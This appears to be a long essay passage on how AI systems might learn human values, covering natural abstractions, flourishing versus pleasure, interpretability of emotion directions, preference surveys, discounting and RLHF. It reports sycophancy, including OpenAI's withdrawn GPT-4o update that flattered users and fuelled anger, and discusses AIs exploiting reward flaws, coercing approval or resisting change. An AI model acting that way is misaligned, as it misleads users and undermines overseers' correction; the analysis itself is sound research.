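*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge on the same concepts mainly because they have similar senses, surroundings, memory limits and goals. The essay illustrates the role of goals with an imaginary game in which a player moves a cursor around a board of 36 black or white squares and flips their colours. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a black square in the middle with a white border. If both have too little memory to treat every square separately, the first will probably form a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the middle, although they see the same board.

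A defender of the hypothesis replied that it applies to systems with fairly general abilities. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as people's abilities grew. A narrower system uses only some of the natural concepts, and its senses and goals affect which ones. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals ended up with different concepts.

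On this view, a player who might have to produce any pattern on the board would need both concepts. That is a reasonable answer, but it concerns which concepts a system has, not which of them guides its behaviour. An assistant trained to win approval would need the concept of what pleases people. It might also have learned the concept of flourishing from reading so much about human lives, but make little use of it.

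### Too many natural concepts

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner pointed out that designers could also face the opposite problem, too many natural abstractions. People talk about one another in many ways, each with its own concepts, and they call more than one of these concepts "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, he argued, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are. They might even blend into one another.

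The smoker shows how this could happen. His enjoyment predicts his expression when he inhales, his choices predict tomorrow's purchases, the things he endorses predict his New Year's resolution, and how his life is going predicts something about his health and friendships at sixty. An AI that could predict all of this would have concepts for a momentary brain state, a pattern of choice, a considered judgement and a fulfilling life. Each of these is a plausible meaning of "his values".

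Labelled examples would help only if they separated these concepts. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear the word. A child who has narrowed the meaning to about a thousand candidates needs only ten examples if each rules out half of those that remain. But an AI could not learn from a thousand pictures of laughing families whether the label referred to the laughter or to the family. Designers would need examples of people who feel good without living a fulfilling life, such as a contented addict, or the reverse, such as an exhausted new father who is glad of his life. They would have to decide for themselves how to label these examples.

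One reply to Steiner is that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more of the systems that can learn efficiently about our world favour it, and if it is easier to locate in an efficient model of that world. An AI would then be most likely to use the most natural version of a concept. The writer guessed that this version would be a compact summary of the values we would want a powerful system to pursue, not the values themselves. A reader pointed out that this seems to concede the objection, because the AI would learn something other than what we wanted. "Seems good but is really bad" may also be a natural concept, since anyone who predicts scams, advertising or politics needs it.

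### A brain state or a whole life

If naturalness comes in degrees, we can ask whether a pleasant brain state or a fulfilling life is more natural. A concept takes up memory but makes up for it by improving predictions. Suppose a concept of pleasure takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 1 bit for each passage of text it helps predict, while a concept of a fulfilling life takes 50,000 bits and saves 2 bits per passage.

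| Passages that the concept helps to predict | Net saving from pleasure | Net saving from a fulfilling life |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 9,000 bits | −30,000 bits |
| **1,000,000** | 999,000 bits | 1,950,000 bits |

With these figures, a small learner would keep only the concept of pleasure, while a large one would benefit from having both concepts. Steiner worried about the second case.

Pleasure seems simple to represent because its physiology may be as compact as Berridge's hedonic hotspots, although the brain scans suggested that it is more spread out. A compact physiology would matter more to an AI trained on brain recordings than to one that learns from text and has no direct observations of the brain.

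The concept of a fulfilling life should help predict more than the concept of a pleasant moment. Knowing that a man's life is going well should help predict whether he will keep his job, see his friends and cope with an illness, whereas knowing that he is enjoying his lunch helps predict the next few minutes. Still, the survey models' poor predictions for individuals suggest that knowing how his life is going will not help very much. People often write about how lives go, in novels, biographies, obituaries and letters of advice, but they write at least as often about passing feelings, in everything from love songs to complaints about hotels. Forming both concepts should therefore help a large language model predict text, and the concept of pleasantness is likely to be easier to find.

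### What researchers have found inside language models

A language model converts text into lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, look for directions in these numbers, meaning patterns of change that correspond to a concept. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that predict and influence its behavior. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the emotion findings in two models that anyone can download, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). It also suggests that different models can form similar representations through different computations.

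*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found valence in a model's internal numbers using only about nine names of emotions and 450 unlabelled sentences. The usual method is to label thousands of sentences as positive or negative and train a classifier on those numbers. The study instead located a central point for each emotion, then found the direction along which the nine points were most spread out. That direction was valence, because pleasantness accounts for more of the variation in emotional text than anything else does.

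The study also found a valence direction in systems that process images, sounds and recordings of human brain activity, which shared no initial training with one another. This is better evidence for a natural abstraction than agreement between language models, which all learn from similar human writing. But the researchers had to fit the direction separately for each kind of data rather than carry it over from text.

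A direction that predicts emotion may not represent emotion in any rich sense. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) warns that a model that only recognises the word "rejected" could produce the same signal. The researchers therefore intervened inside models to find which layers mattered, and used a test that controlled for topic. They conclude that the valence representations they identified behave as manipulable directions.

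These results concern the emotional tone of a text, which can differ sharply from how someone's life is going. Someone with a very good life may write a diary entry about a miserable night of revision, and someone who is neglecting his children may write a cheerful one. Designers who mistook the valence direction for flourishing would accidentally choose a momentary target. To find the life-wide concept, researchers could write pairs of stories in which the mood is the same but one life is going better than the other, and other pairs in which the lives are going about equally well but the moods differ. They would then need to find a direction that tracked how well the lives were going in both sets.

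Other researchers have looked for values directly, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. Hedonism is one of the ten, along with values such as benevolence, achievement, security and tradition. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts a direction for each value by taking the model's average internal numbers on text that expresses the value and subtracting its averages on other text. If a model had only two internal numbers, for example, they might average (3, 5) on benevolent text and (3, 1) on other text. The direction for benevolence would then be (0, 4), and adding it to the model's numbers while it writes should make its answers more benevolent.

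Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) steers models with such directions, and finds that pushing a response towards one value also moves it towards neighbouring values and away from opposing ones. This suggests that models represent some of the trade-offs between values as well as the values themselves. These trade-offs don't show which balance is best for a particular person, so the study takes each person's balance from a questionnaire.

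### Making flourishing the goal

In 2023 Byrnes set out a plan for installing such a concept as an AI's goal, and called the result "mediocre alignment". He had in mind a future system with two main learned parts. One is a model of the world, and the other is a value function that scores how appealing each thought is. He compares the plan to what happens when a teenager's idol declares that the moon is wonderful. The teenager becomes a devoted fan, and from then on any thought that involves the moon, from telescopes to trading cards, is more attractive. The designers would try to turn the AI into a fan of human flourishing:

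1. They train the AI until it understands ordinary human concepts, but stop before it is willing and able to resist being changed.
2. They show it videos in which people say "human flourishing", and record which of its artificial neurons respond.
3. They check what those neurons represent, since they might stand only for somebody saying the words.
4. They edit the value function so that this concept has a very high score, and perhaps set every other score to zero.

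A thought gets its score from the concepts it contains. If flourishing scores 100 and makes up a fifth of the thought "recharge my battery so that I can help run a clinic", the thought scores 20. The AI would therefore recharge, even though recharging alone scores nothing. Byrnes thinks a realistic system would also need to attach value directly to useful habits like recharging, and he admits these habits might then compete with flourishing.

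The plan has an answer to the heroin objection. An AI that cares about flourishing would use its present values to judge any scheme to deceive itself, and would reject it because a false belief that people were flourishing wouldn't help them. But this only keeps the AI faithful to the concept its designers installed, which may not be the one they intended. Similarly, someone who wants family harmony but thinks harmony means never arguing may sincerely pursue it by preventing every difficult conversation.

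Developers can already carry out part of the plan. In 2024 Anthropic found the pattern that represents the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its models and amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge in almost every answer, and when asked about its physical form, it said that it was the bridge. Amplifying the pattern made the model preoccupied with the concept, which is different from making it want the bridge to survive. Byrnes wants to change how appealing a concept is to a system, which may be hard if the system doesn't keep its beliefs separate from its desires. Wentworth, who proposed a similar plan in 2022, expects a single learned structure to contain both.

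In 2023, Byrnes was already unsure whether his plan would lead to a good future. For example, he thought the AI might stop people from altering themselves with technology, because the result would no longer match its concept of a human. He is more pessimistic in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, because concepts are loose bundles of associations that change as a system learns and as the world changes. His example is an AI that wants to be corrigible, meaning helpful and open to correction, and considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This fits some of the associations of "corrigible" and conflicts with others, and he thinks the associations of "flourishing" could conflict in the same way. A powerful AI could create many stranger situations, and nobody knows how its concept of flourishing would apply to them.

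He also thinks that people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When we ask whether an unfamiliar way of living counts as flourishing, we imagine it from several angles and notice how we feel about it. The concept seems to extend easily to new cases because we apply our whole moral sense to each one. An AI that had learned only the pattern of past examples would have no such reactions, and could make mistakes that seem obvious to us.

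He thinks it would be unsafe to instead keep training the AI's desires as it meets new situations. The training needs a reward, and the more closely the AI's desires match that reward, the more the AI will exploit any flaws in it. If people's approval is part of the reward, the AI could force them to approve.

One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction society is flourishing. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and reactions to it, so these cases are not really new to the models. The real future may be as unfamiliar to them as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. A reader of his essay countered that much of morality comes from culture rather than inborn reactions, and that models such as Claude Opus can already apply what they have learned from culture to fairly unusual cases.

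The reader's point is a reason to expect fewer blatant mistakes in situations like those people have discussed. It is less reassuring about a world the AI has transformed, because nobody will have written about how it feels to live there. The AI could describe such a world to people and ask their opinion before creating it, but its designers would then be relying on those answers as well as on the concept they had found in the AI.

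## What people choose and say they want

An AI could describe a new way of living to people and ask either whether they would choose it or whether it would make them happier. If people cared only about their own happiness, both questions would get the same answer. A group of economists has tested whether the answers match, using much more ordinary decisions.

### Happiness and choice

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios with two options each. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only six hours of sleep. Most participants said both which option would make them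 happier and which they would choose.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied a lot between scenarios. The table shows some of the students' answers, leaving out students who thought the options would make them equally happy.

| Scenario | Same option for both questions | Main disagreement | Opposite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple or orange** | 95% | 3% | 2% |
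| **Stay up with friends or go to bed** | 77% | 17% happier in bed, would stay up | 6% |
| **Sleep or income** | 75% | 23% happier with sleep, would take the money | 1% |
| **Selective college or lively one** | 75% | 22% happier at the lively one, would pick the selective one | 3% |
| **Interesting internship or useful one** | 62% | 35% happier in the interesting one, would take the useful one | 3% |

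In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier. Carelessness alone should produce disagreements between the two answers about equally often in both directions, and only the choice of fruit fits that pattern.

The internship and selective college examples suggest that people give up some happiness for long-term goals. But the students who would stay up late chose an enjoyable hour over an option they expected to make them happier. So a system that learned from people's choices instead of their predicted happiness would not always give more weight to the long term.

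To find out what else people cared about, the researchers asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. After happiness, the best predictors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more in some of the big decisions, such as the choice of internship, where happiness alone explained 24% of the variation and all twelve aspects explained 37%.

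Some of the disagreements could still be mistakes, but when the researchers asked the students directly, only 7% said that any disagreement between their answers was an error, and 23% thought they would regret one. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would want themselves to choose. Their answers differed from what they expected to choose in 28% of cases. The other aspects of life still mattered when the researchers excluded those cases, so weak willpower doesn't explain most of the gap.

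The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same people which option they would choose and which would make them happier may have encouraged them to give different answers. When a separate group answered each question, the average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who thought it would make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

The same group later studied a real decision. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, they surveyed students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. These rankings matched the students' predictions of their own happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some had put prestige first, or a location that their spouse preferred. Medical students think about this decision for years, so carelessness is unlikely to explain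 the mismatches. The study compared the students' choices with their predictions, so they could still have been wrong about which hospital would make them happy.

### Weighing the parts of a life

If happiness is only part of what people want, a value learner needs to know the other parts and how much each one matters. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2014) collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. It then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in two to six of these aspects. For example, one option might offer somewhat better health and the other slightly more freedom of choice.

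Because a computer picked the aspects at random, the researchers could estimate a separate weight for each. These are some of the results for choices about people's own lives:

| Aspect | Rank |
|---|---|
| **Overall well-being of you and your family** | 1 |
| **Health** | 3 |
| **Being a good person and living by your values** | 4 |
| **Financial security** | 6 |
| **A life that has meaning and value** | 10 |
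| **Life satisfaction** | 11 |
| **How much of the time you feel happy** | 31 |
| **How happy you feel** | 39 |
| **Not feeling anxious** | 92 |

The top aspect, a family's well-being, had a weight of 0.46, and freedom from anxiety had 0.13. If one option is much better for a family's well-being and the other gives much more freedom from anxiety, the model predicts a preference of 0.46 − 0.13 = 0.33 for the first, on a scale where 0 is indifference and 1 is a strong preference.

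In these answers, people put life-wide goods above passing feelings, but they may have flattered themselves. Social status, power over others and a high relative income ranked lowest, with weights near or below zero, even though status had helped to predict choices in the earlier survey. Benjamin and colleagues conjecture that people reported the preferences they would like to have. A designer might prefer to use those, just as an assistant might reasonably support a smoker's wish to quit. But a system that used them would serve people as they would like to be, and would predict poorly whether they would be content with a modest job title.

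The weights also apply only to small changes from people's present lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between happier lives and healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happier lives, and healthier people the healthier ones. If a system made people happier before asking what they wanted, they might care more about happiness than they had before.

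In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more than a million choices by 3,358 people. Family well-being, financial security and health again mattered most, and the paper suggests that theories of well-being overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. Preferences differed substantially between individuals but not between demographic groups, so knowing a woman's age and income would reveal little about how much she values each aspect of well-being.

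Most people still want to be happy. According to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, 97% of people in a cross-cultural study would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, and more than 70% would ideally be happier than they were. But people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tended to want the most happiness. An AI that assumed everyone wanted as much happiness as possible would fit those societies best.

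Questions about happiness are also ambiguous about time. In *What do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking about when they answered standard well-being questions. The period people had in mind varied by question and social group, and often wasn't the one researchers had assumed. UCLA Anderson Review reports that unemployed people tend to answer about their present misery, while older people consider more of their lives. In a blog post about the study, also titled *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Kimball complains that some economists treat the answers as a measure of well-being at the moment, while others treat the same answers as a measure of a whole life. Small changes in wording moved people towards the intended period, so an AI that learns values by asking people could at least specify which period it meant.

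### Testing the experience machine

In Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, people weigh pleasant experiences against contact with reality. Most people refuse to plug in. In a study published in 2014, the philosopher Dan Weijers presented a version of the original story, and 84% of participants chose reality. But some gave reasons unrelated to reality, such as a fear that the machine would break down, which the story rules out.

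The refusal could also come from a preference for the life one already has. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave or stay. He told different groups different things about the life outside.

| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| **No information** | 46% |
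| **A prisoner in a maximum-security prison** | 87% |
| **A multimillionaire artist in Monaco** | 50% |

If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all of them would leave, even for the prison. Most would probably leave for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure, yet about half stayed, which suggests that many people are attached to the life they know. But a wish for familiar, pleasant experiences can't easily explain why about half left when they knew nothing about the life outside. Each group had only about two dozen students, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

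De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. But people may also stay because of something they value. A woman who leaves the machine loses the husband and children she has known, even if they were never real. She might stay because she loves them, and a value learner that corrected for her attachment as a bias would ignore one of the things she cares about most.

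Weijers tried to reduce the influence of the status quo by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. 55% of respondents thought the machine would be better for him. People may also take fewer risks with their own lives than with a stranger's, so the change in starting point might not explain the whole difference.

In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven varied the method instead. They found that 29% of people would connect to a machine, 53% would take a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People seem more willing to accept help with feeling good when it lets them carry on with their lives.

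Together, these experiments weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Many people care about reality, but less uniformly than his original story suggests, and their answers depend heavily on whether they start inside or outside the simulation. An AI that moved people into simulations before asking for their consent would probably get it more often than one that asked first.

### When plans reverse

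Even with a fixed starting point, people's choices can change as an outcome gets closer. A smoker may plan to abstain next month, for example, and then light up when the time comes. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this change by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and someone can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 15.

| Viewed from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 15 |
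|---|---|---|
| **Day 0** | 10/3 = 3.33 | 15/4 = 3.75 |
| **Day 5** | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| **Day 10** | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On day 0 the person prefers to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 they take the smaller one, even though the rewards haven't changed. This would not happen if they discounted future rewards by a constant percentage each day. At 5% a day, for example, the larger reward would be worth about 1.16 times as much as the smaller one on both days.

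A value learner that saw only the person's plans would conclude that they were patient, while one that saw only their last-minute choices would conclude that they were impatient. With more observations of both kinds, the learner could estimate k more precisely, but it still could not determine which day's preference to serve.

People sometimes choose to limit their own future choices, which gives the learner another kind of evidence. In 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported an experiment in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. Anyone who signed up lost their deposit if a urine test after six months showed they were still smoking. Only 11% of those offered the account took it, but smokers who were offered it were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not.

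The smokers who signed up apparently wanted help against their own later choices. Of the other 89%, some may not have wanted to quit, while others may have expected to fail, or to succeed without help.

Evans and his colleagues' model of the smoker's inconsistency includes part of this difference. They distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee that their preferences will reverse, from sophisticated agents, who do. A naive person who wants to eat at a vegetarian café may take the shortest route, pass a doughnut shop and give in, while a sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. They treat this detour as evidence of what the person wants, whereas a model without temptation would have trouble explaining it.

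An agent in the model judges an action a in situation s, at a delay of d, by

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted value of the action, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the agent expects to do there. The naive agent predicts a′ by assuming its later self will still measure delays from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero when predicting a′, because the next situation will be the present when it arrives. The learner simulates many possible agents, with different values, discount rates and degrees of foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to those whose behaviour matches the person's.

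Suppose that someone plans on day 0 to wait for the reward of 15, then takes the reward of 10 on day 10, and that people choose noisily, with probabilities proportional to exp(value). A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 makes the first choice with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.92, so the probability of both is 0.56. Someone who doesn't discount at all makes the first with probability 0.993 but the second with probability 0.007, so the probability of both is about 0.007. The two choices are therefore about 84 times as probable under the discounting model. Treating both choices as coin tosses would give 0.25, which is a better fit than the model without discounting but a worse fit than the hyperbolic one.

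The learner has good evidence here that the person discounts hyperbolically, but none that discounting this way is a mistake. Another designer could use the same model and decide that the system should satisfy whatever preference the person has each day.

### Preferences and errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general version of this problem in 2018. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour. The person who planned to wait and then took the smaller reward could fit any of these descriptions:

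| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| **Prefers 15 to 10** | Plans well but is impatient |
| **Rewards whatever the person does at each moment** | Perfectly rational |
| **Punishes whatever the person does at each moment** | Always makes the worst possible choice |
| **Values nothing** | Behaves this way regardless of reward |

The first description seems sensible and the others seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann showed why a rule that favours simple explanations can't exclude the absurd ones. They measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour are enough to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three absurd descriptions need little more than the behaviour and a few fixed instructions, such as "reward whatever this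 program does", so they are nearly as simple as any description can be.

The sensible description will probably be longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Even if it were the shortest, a learner could use a few extra instructions to reverse both its planner and its reward function, and get a description of someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

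The learner therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from behaviour, however much it observes. It might assume that people who express regret have usually made a mistake, or that people usually choose better options over worse ones. A fairly small set of assumptions may be enough for many cases, since people often agree about when a friend has acted against her own interests. They agree less about the cases that matter for the time horizon, such as whether someone who gives up a career to travel is being impulsive or has finally worked out what she wants.

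One way to supply these assumptions is to list known biases, as Evans and his colleagues do with discounting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the list depends on what psychologists happen to know, and that a missing bias would lead to wrong conclusions about people's preferences. Learning the biases from data along with the preferences brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, unless something limits which errors are possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. Such models would exclude someone who always chooses the worst option, because finding it takes as much thought as finding the best.

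A different response is to give up the idea that one set of true preferences lies behind the behaviour. Several models of the same person may be acceptable, and the system could ask the person which one to use. The smoker might tell it to treat his cravings as interference. This is circular, because the system needs some way of interpreting his answer before it can decide how to interpret him. But it gives him a say in a decision that the designer would otherwise make alone.

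### Asking about goals and reasons

Researchers can also ask people directly about their lasting values, for instance through questions about life goals. Under one strict definition, an aim is a life goal only if the person pursues it for its own sake, tries not to lose interest in it and looks for better ways to achieve it in every part of life. A professor who would happily leave academia for a job with the same status and intellectual interest therefore has only a plan for meeting those needs, while one who would keep doing her research unpaid may have a life goal.

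Life goals also differ in how an AI could help with them. Someone who wants to cure a disease could let an AI do it and the goal would be met, but a man who wants to be a good father could not let an AI raise his children, however well they turned out, because his goal is about how he lives. A system that recorded only outcomes could not distinguish between these two kinds of goal.

Stated goals can still be poor guides. Someone who is afraid to leave her house might sincerely say she wants a quiet life at home. Psychologists have also found that people's reasons for pursuing a goal matter. In 1999, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot reported that students gained more well-being from reaching goals they had pursued out of interest or conviction than from those they had pursued out of guilt or pressure. Many people may also have no life goals in the strict sense, or may find after long reflection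 that several goals still seem equally good. A system that required an answer from them might create a goal instead of discovering one.

Asking people for their reasons can give an AI system information that their choices leave out. Two students might both take a boring internship over an interesting one, the first to help support her family and the second for the prestige. If both families came into money, the first student might switch to the interesting internship, but the second would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values like these, and that AI systems should learn the concepts people use to evaluate their options.

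Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed a way to collect such reasons in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define a value by what someone pays attention to when making a choice that is meaningful to them, and they distinguish this from slogans and from goals that are only a means to something else. Their method has three main steps:

1. A chatbot shows the participant a difficult question that someone might ask an AI, and interviews them about how the AI should respond and what it should pay attention to.
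2. It summarises the answer on a "values card", which lists the things to attend to. The participant checks the card.
3. Participants read short stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular situation, and judge whether each person has become wiser.

The researchers arrange these judgements in a moral graph, where an arrow from one value to another means that participants considered the second wiser in that situation. An AI could then give more weight to the values with the most support.

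If the smoker asked for advice, one participant might say that the AI should respect his freedom, and another that it should protect his health. When the interviewer asks what to pay attention to, the first participant might mention moments when the smoker seems to be deciding for himself, and the second might mention things he would like to be able to do at seventy. An assistant could attend to both, even though the participants' initial answers sound opposed. Participants could judge whether someone who considered only the smoker's freedom to decide, and then learned to consider his later life too, had become wiser.

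Klingefjord and his co-authors tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

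This is encouraging, because we might expect people who disagree about abortion to reject the result. But the approval figures measure how people felt about the process soon after taking part, much like the ratings used to train chat models. A fluent chatbot could write a card that sounded wiser than anything the participant had in mind, and the participant might gladly accept it. Language models also wrote the stories about people changing their values, so the way a story was told could affect which value seemed wiser. The interviews covered how an AI should answer particular questions, which is much narrower than how someone wants their life to go.

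Some of these values may prove temporary within a year. Researchers could check by interviewing the same people again a year later, without showing them their old cards, and comparing the new cards with the old. They could also give some participants advice based on their cards and others advice based on their stated preferences, then compare how many in each group still stood by what they had done. If the card-based advice did no better, the interviews would have produced values that people like to read about themselves, and designers would have little reason to prefer the interviews to simpler questions.

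## Chat assistants trained on approval in the moment

Developers of chat assistants mostly train them on people's immediate judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They seldom interview people about their values or check a year later whether the assistant's advice helped. Immediate judgements work well for requests such as summarising a document, because a reader can judge the summary at once. But people now also ask assistants whether to change careers or apologise to a sister, and they may not know for months whether the answer was good.

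### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLHF has two stages. In the first, a rater reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer y a score r(x, y). They assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

This is the formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan apply to all human behaviour, with only two options and β set to 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 62% of raters will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and a surprising choice moves them further than an expected one.

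In the second stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the assistant learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − τ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, π₀ is that probability before this stage began, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best balance, the final probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

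A mild preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate the less popular answer. Suppose someone shows the assistant a weak business plan, and the original model gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a frank one 90% of the time. If 62% of raters prefer the flattering answer, it scores 0.5 higher. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(5), or about 148. The assistant then flatters 94% of the time, even though 38% of raters preferred the frank answer.

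Neither stage records what happens after the answer. A rater can try to predict whether the advice will work, but the reward model gets no correction if the prediction is wrong. Training counts no rewards after the answer, so it omits the γV(s′) term from V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′), the equation that adds expected future rewards to the present one. Developers want helpful answers and use approval as evidence of them, but the assistant learns to maximise predicted approval.

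In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". Some developers also train models to follow written principles, as Anthropic does with Constitutional AI. Denton and colleagues note that these methods rely less on people's preferences but still generally evaluate outputs in isolation.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

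On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted on Willison's technology blog, 2025). It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that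 its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ChatGPT users, who should know more about their own circumstances than a paid rater does. This knowledge did not help, because they were still judging one answer at a time.

This diagnosis comes from OpenAI, and training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the company also changed the model's hidden instructions when it withdrew the update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Spec already had a section against sycophancy, so OpenAI had trained the model towards a different target from the one it had written down.

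In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and instructions to steer models away from flattery. It also conceded that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In August 2025 the company wrote that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

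Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Both companies' statements describe intentions, and neither explains how the company would find out whether users' lives had gone better. Return visits are poor evidence of that if people also come back to be flattered.

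### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Experiments suggest that they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

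The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a flattering or a critical model.

After discussing a real conflict, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. People also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence on their judgement.

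An assistant trained on these participants' ratings would learn to flatter. The sister or colleague on the other side of the conflict would miss out on an apology, and developers would never ask her to rate the assistant's response.

The researchers compared flattery with criticism because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference arose because flattery discouraged apologies and how much because criticism encouraged them. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not find out whether people later made up.

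### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 adults in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and followed up two to three weeks later. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions for each group. A ninth group talked about hobbies for comparison.

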